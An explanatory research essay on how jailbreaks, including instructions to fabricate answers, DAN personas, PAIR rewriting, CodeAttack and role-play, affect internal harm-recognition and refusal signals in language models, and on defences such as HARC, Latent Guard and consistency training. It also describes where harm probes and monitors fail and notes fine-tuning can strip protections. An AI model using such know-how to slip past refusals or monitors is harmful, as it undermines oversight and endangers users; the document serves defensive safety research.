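When a user adds an instruction to make something up and the model then answers a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Zhou and colleagues' claim that a request for a false answer seems harmless is an example of the first explanation. The second fits pressure to comply more naturally, since telling a model not to refuse doesn't disguise the request.

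To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to read harm recognition from the model's activations, separately from its decision to refuse.

### A simple rule for both accounts

As an illustration, suppose that a model refuses whenever

$$h - d > \tau,$$

where $h$ is how harmful the request seems to the model, $d$ is the demand to comply and $\tau$ is a threshold. The numbers below are invented, and real models may not follow such a rule. Let the threshold be 3.

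| Prompt | Perceived harm $h$ | Demand $d$ | $h - d$ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 2 | 6 | Refuses |
| Request for a false answer, if it lowers perceived harm | 4 | 2 | 2 | Answers |
| Compliance pressure, if it raises the demand | 8 | 6 | 2 | Answers |
| A prompt that does some of each | 6 | 4 | 2 | Answers |

A probe for perceived harm would read 4 for the request for a false answer and 8 under compliance pressure, while a probe for the decision to refuse would read 2 in both cases. So if researchers find only that a jailbreak weakens the refusal direction, they still don't know whether the model missed the harm or recognized it and answered anyway.

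The plain request is 3 above the threshold, so the model answers once the fall in perceived harm and the rise in demand total at least 3. In the last row, each change contributes 2, so neither would be enough alone. Requests for false answers may well belong in that row, because they are also instructions and could raise the demand.

Steering towards harm would not show which account is right either. Adding 4 to perceived harm brings both the request for a false answer and the prompt with compliance pressure back up to 6, and the model refuses again. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to measure perceived harm before they change it.

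A model might also recognise the harm and answer anyway without any rise in demand. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on detecting disguised jailbreaks, assumes that a model decides whether to comply by weighing a task's reward against its penalty. In this account, the prompt's framing changes how much the reward and penalty count, but not the reward and penalty themselves. In the rule above, this would mean multiplying $h$ by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, the plain request would score 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 and get an answer, while a harm probe would still read 8. An unchanged harm reading is therefore evidence that the model didn't miss the harm, but it doesn't show that the demand rose.

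### Evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate

The rule treats recognising harm and refusing as separate steps. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind the false-answer jailbreak, presented an early version of this view. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones with more than 95% accuracy, and they did about as well on models without safety training. The researchers conclude that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining, and that safety training then links this recognition, in the middle layers, to the words that begin a refusal.

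They also argue that jailbreaks break the link but leave the early recognition intact, because classifiers could still distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and ordinary requests. That evidence is weak because two of their three jailbreaks were GCG and DeepInception, which a classifier could identify by their odd characters and layered fiction even if the model did not recognize the harm.

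In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS, 2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Models refused much less often without those formatting tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at those tokens.

The informative cases are those where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered were close to harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, and the harmful requests it answered were closer to harmless requests it answered.

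This gave the researchers a harm direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to show that the directions do different things. They told the model what a user wanted, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these results:

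| What the user wants | Normal reply | After a change along the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (harm added) | No |
| To do something dangerous | Certainly | No (harm subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction to the question about the cake produced "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal, so the harm direction can't be just another refusal direction. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm is less clear. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction directly triggers words such as "No", which is also the right reply about the cake. If the direction had also made the cake seem more harmful to the model, its push towards "No" could have hidden the change.

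A reader of their LessWrong post about the work similarly objected that a model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than declined it. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words of a refusal.

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate harm recognition by switching off the attention heads most responsible for refusal, then looking for the direction that still separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, this direction was nearly opposite to the refusal direction in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers, the two were hardly more related than random directions.

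Wu and colleagues turned off the refusal heads and then added increasing amounts of the harm direction. The output became more toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This is partly expected, because they had already disabled the parts that produce refusals. The result suggests that harm recognition can lead to refusal only through those heads, so the two may still be connected in a working model.

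A test on working models used 100 harmless but ambiguous prompts, such as one about how to silence someone, which a model would normally take as a question about noise. Adding the harm direction raised the share of prompts interpreted as sinister from 27% to 74% in Mistral and from 8% to 96% in Qwen, and both models refused more than 93% of the prompts they interpreted that way. Only Llama fit the description "knowing without acting" in this test. It interpreted 42% of the prompts as sinister but refused only about a tenth of those, and usually wrote something dark with a warning attached.

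### What jailbreaks do to each signal

Even if harm and refusal have separate signals, a jailbreak could weaken both. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more evidence that models miss the harm. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, and the effective ones lowered perceived harm in most of the four models. However, they measured harm at the marker that ends the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues later found mostly the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues knew of this risk and also tried a harm direction averaged over all tokens.

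The jailbreaks that lowered perceived harm most were not clearly the most successful. This is compatible with missed harm, because the rule also takes the demand into account. If a jailbreak lowers harm from 8 to 5.5 and leaves the demand at 2, the difference is 3.5 and the model refuses. If it lowers harm only to 6 but raises the demand to 4, the difference is 2 and the model answers. *JailbreakLens* (2024) also suggests that lower perceived harm and weaker refusal tend to occur together. Jailbreaks that suppressed refusal signals more strongly usually made harmful prompts look more like safe ones internally.

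Ball and colleagues computed a direction for each jailbreak by comparing activations on prompts with and without the jailbreak. On prompts where jailbreaks had always succeeded, they then subtracted the direction for refusal suppression, the jailbreak most similar to a ban on refusing. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 5% in every model, whereas subtracting a random direction left it between 57% and 71%. The jailbreaks apparently share something, which could be lower perceived harm, stronger pressure to comply, or both.

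Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the effect depends on the attack. They measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now", a persona) | High | Low |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | Low | High |
| CodeAttack (a request disguised as code) | Low | Low |

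DAN fits the override account, and CodeAttack fits the missed-harm account. PAIR is harder to explain because the refusal signal is high but the model still answers. The refusal direction evidently doesn't capture everything that determines whether a model refuses.

The DAN result is the most relevant here because the version Tseng and colleagues tested also included an instruction to make up information instead of declining. If Chua and colleagues used a similar version, then a prompt with that instruction left the model's recognition of harm intact. The model may still have answered because of the persona rather than the instruction.

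The harm signal also returned once the model began to write its reply. Over the first 32 tokens, the signals for DAN and PAIR were similar to those for ordinary harmful text, but those for CodeAttack were weaker. A model might therefore miss the harm in a request for a false answer but detect it a few words into the answer.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports an especially clear case of a model that recognises harm and answers anyway. The attack starts the model's reply for it with a few agreeable words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a harm probe averaged 0.975 on the harmful requests the model answered under the attack, compared with 0.966 on harmful requests it refused without the attack and 0.055 on harmless ones.

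Kwon's result can't settle what happens with requests for false answers. Kwon read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the words added by the attack. Because a model processes text in order, the reading has to be the same with and without the attack, as Kwon points out. An instruction to fabricate is part of the prompt, so the model has already processed it by the last token, and the instruction could have changed how harmful the request seems.

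### Fiction, role-play and requests for false answers

Apparently nobody has published a study that probes harm recognition while a model responds to a request for a false answer. The only evidence for the claim that models don't recognise the harm in such requests is therefore behavioural.

The closest evidence is about role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests inside four fictional or professional scenarios, such as a military intelligence task. Average refusal rates in four open-weight models fell from between 41% and 99% to at most about 10%. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the average difference between the activations of the harmful and harmless requests, first without role-play ($r$) and then with it ($\delta$), and computed how much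 of it remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the difference was as strong as without role-play, and 0 means it had disappeared along that direction. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the value was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. When the model still refused, the value where the reply begins was 0.26 to 0.30. For most of the models, the researchers also removed a system message when they added the role-play, which could have affected the result. They made no such change for Gemma, and the pattern was the same.

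These figures favour the override account. In the illustration, keeping 0.75 to 0.80 of a perceived harm of 8 leaves 6 to 6.4, still enough for a refusal if the demand stays at 2. But the measure compares two requests inside the same role-play, so any change that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose the harmful request starts at 8 and the harmless one at 1, and role-play lowers both by 4. The difference is still 7, so $\rho$ is 1, although the harmful request now seems only half as harmful. A high $\rho$ is therefore compatible with a model that misses the harm.

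Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the parts of the role-play separately. Adding rules and output instructions to a fictional scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the rules raised it by 38.4. Each part had a smaller effect without the other, much as in the last row of the illustration.

Words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" may also act on refusal directly. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and found a direction in the model that responds to these words. In one example, this direction contributed −0.108 to the main refusal direction, compared with +0.517 from the main safety direction in the same layer, so the fictional wording slightly weakened refusal. The example was one handwritten prompt that also contained a persona and a prescribed opening,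 and the researchers did not measure perceived harm separately.

Asking for a false answer changes the harmful request itself, whereas role-play scenarios change only what surrounds it. Harm recognition at that point could therefore fall much further than it does under role-play.

Researchers could test this with four prompts per topic: a harmful question and a harmless one, each with a request for a true answer and a request for a false one. If asking for a false answer makes a harmful question seem safe, it should lower the harm reading much more for the harmful question than for the harmless one. The result might differ for Llama 3, since it refused even to write a false proof. In such a model, asking for a false answer might raise the harm reading of a harmless question.

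The test would need a probe that responds to harm and not to wording, and such a probe is hard to obtain. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on the kinds of prompts used in training. On two new collections of harmful prompts, every probe detected fewer than half, and one detected none of the prompts in one collection. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of some prompts but kept the form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful.

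A probe might give a low reading on a request for a false answer only because its training data contained no such wording, and it might give a high reading because of a single alarming word.

### Defences under each account

If a model recognises harm but answers anyway, its developer can try to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, does this through fine-tuning. For each harmful training prompt, it measures the cosine between the model's activations and the harm direction ($p_{\text{harm}}$), and likewise for the refusal direction ($p_{\text{ref}}$). Training then penalises any shortfall from a margin $m$:

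$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

With a margin of 0.5, a prompt with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all from the refusal term, so training raises the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, training lowers both signals. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harm signal appears only once the model starts to answer.

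The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. PAP rewrites a request using techniques of persuasion.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
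| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

Average scores on tests of general ability barely changed. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama refused 3.5% of the prompts, down from 10.9%. None of the attacks asked for a false answer, but DeepInception, which uses fiction, is fairly close to that, and HARC nearly eliminated its success. Anyone who can retrain the model can easily remove the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

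HARC did little against CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the model detecting almost no harm in those prompts, which leaves the training nothing to amplify. If they are right, and if the model also misses the harm in requests for false answers, HARC would be weak against those requests too. But their formula doesn't quite support this explanation, because the loss is greatest when both signals are low. The training data may instead have contained too few requests disguised as code, in which case adding some might help.

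HARC's success is not evidence for the override account either, because its training loss raises harm recognition as well as refusal. PAIR prompts had a low harm signal before training, but afterwards their activations resembled those of ordinary harmful requests.

A developer can also add a monitor that checks whether the model internally recognizes a request as harmful, without changing the model itself. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which checks whether the model's activations on a request are closer to those for harmful or harmless requests. With Qwen2, it classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Latent Guard also kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

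In the illustration, a monitor that flags perceived harm above 5 would catch the prompt with compliance pressure, where perceived harm stays at 8. It would miss the request for a false answer, where perceived harm falls to 4, because it relies on the same recognition that failed in the model. Monitoring the reply as well could help, because the harm signal returned while models were answering DAN and PAIR prompts. *Hiding in Plain Text* instead tries to separate a prompt's goal from its framing within the activations, so that an innocent framing is less able to hide the goal.

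Such monitors also have the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in probes. Kwon's probe averaged 0.97 on harmful prompts phrased like its training data but 0.49 on harmful prompts with other phrasing. Training it on more varied prompts made it more sensitive, but false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 64%.

Consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same reply however the user frames a request, does not depend on which account is right. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used pairs of prompts: a harmful request that the model refuses, and the same request in disguise. The model writes a reply $y$ to the disguised version $\tilde{x}$. A frozen copy of the original model then computes how likely each token of that reply would have been after the plain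 version $x$. Training reduces the average difference

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{model}}(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Suppose the model opens its reply to the disguised request with "Sure", which had a probability of 0.8, while the copy gives that opening a probability of 0.01 after the plain request. The difference is log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes the opening less likely.

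Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others, using PAIR to disguise the requests. After consistency training, the attack success rate fell from 32% to 0% on Qwen3-4B, from 38% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 36% to 1% on gpt-oss-20b. A separate attacker model trained against each target succeeded about 97% of the time against the original models and about 1% of the time after consistency training. The paper gives conflicting success rates for this attack against an older form of consistency training, from about 5% to 87%, so it is unclear how much better the new method is.

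To extend consistency training to requests for false answers, developers would have to choose the prompt pairs carefully. A dangerous question should get the same refusal whether the user wants a true answer or a false one. But a teacher who asks for a wrong value of 17 + 24 should not get 41, so developers would have to leave harmless questions out or train the model to answer the two versions differently. Fraud complicates this further because the instruction to invent is what makes the request harmful. A model that learned to treat "write up my results" and "write up results I never obtained" alike would either help with the fraud or refuse an honest researcher.
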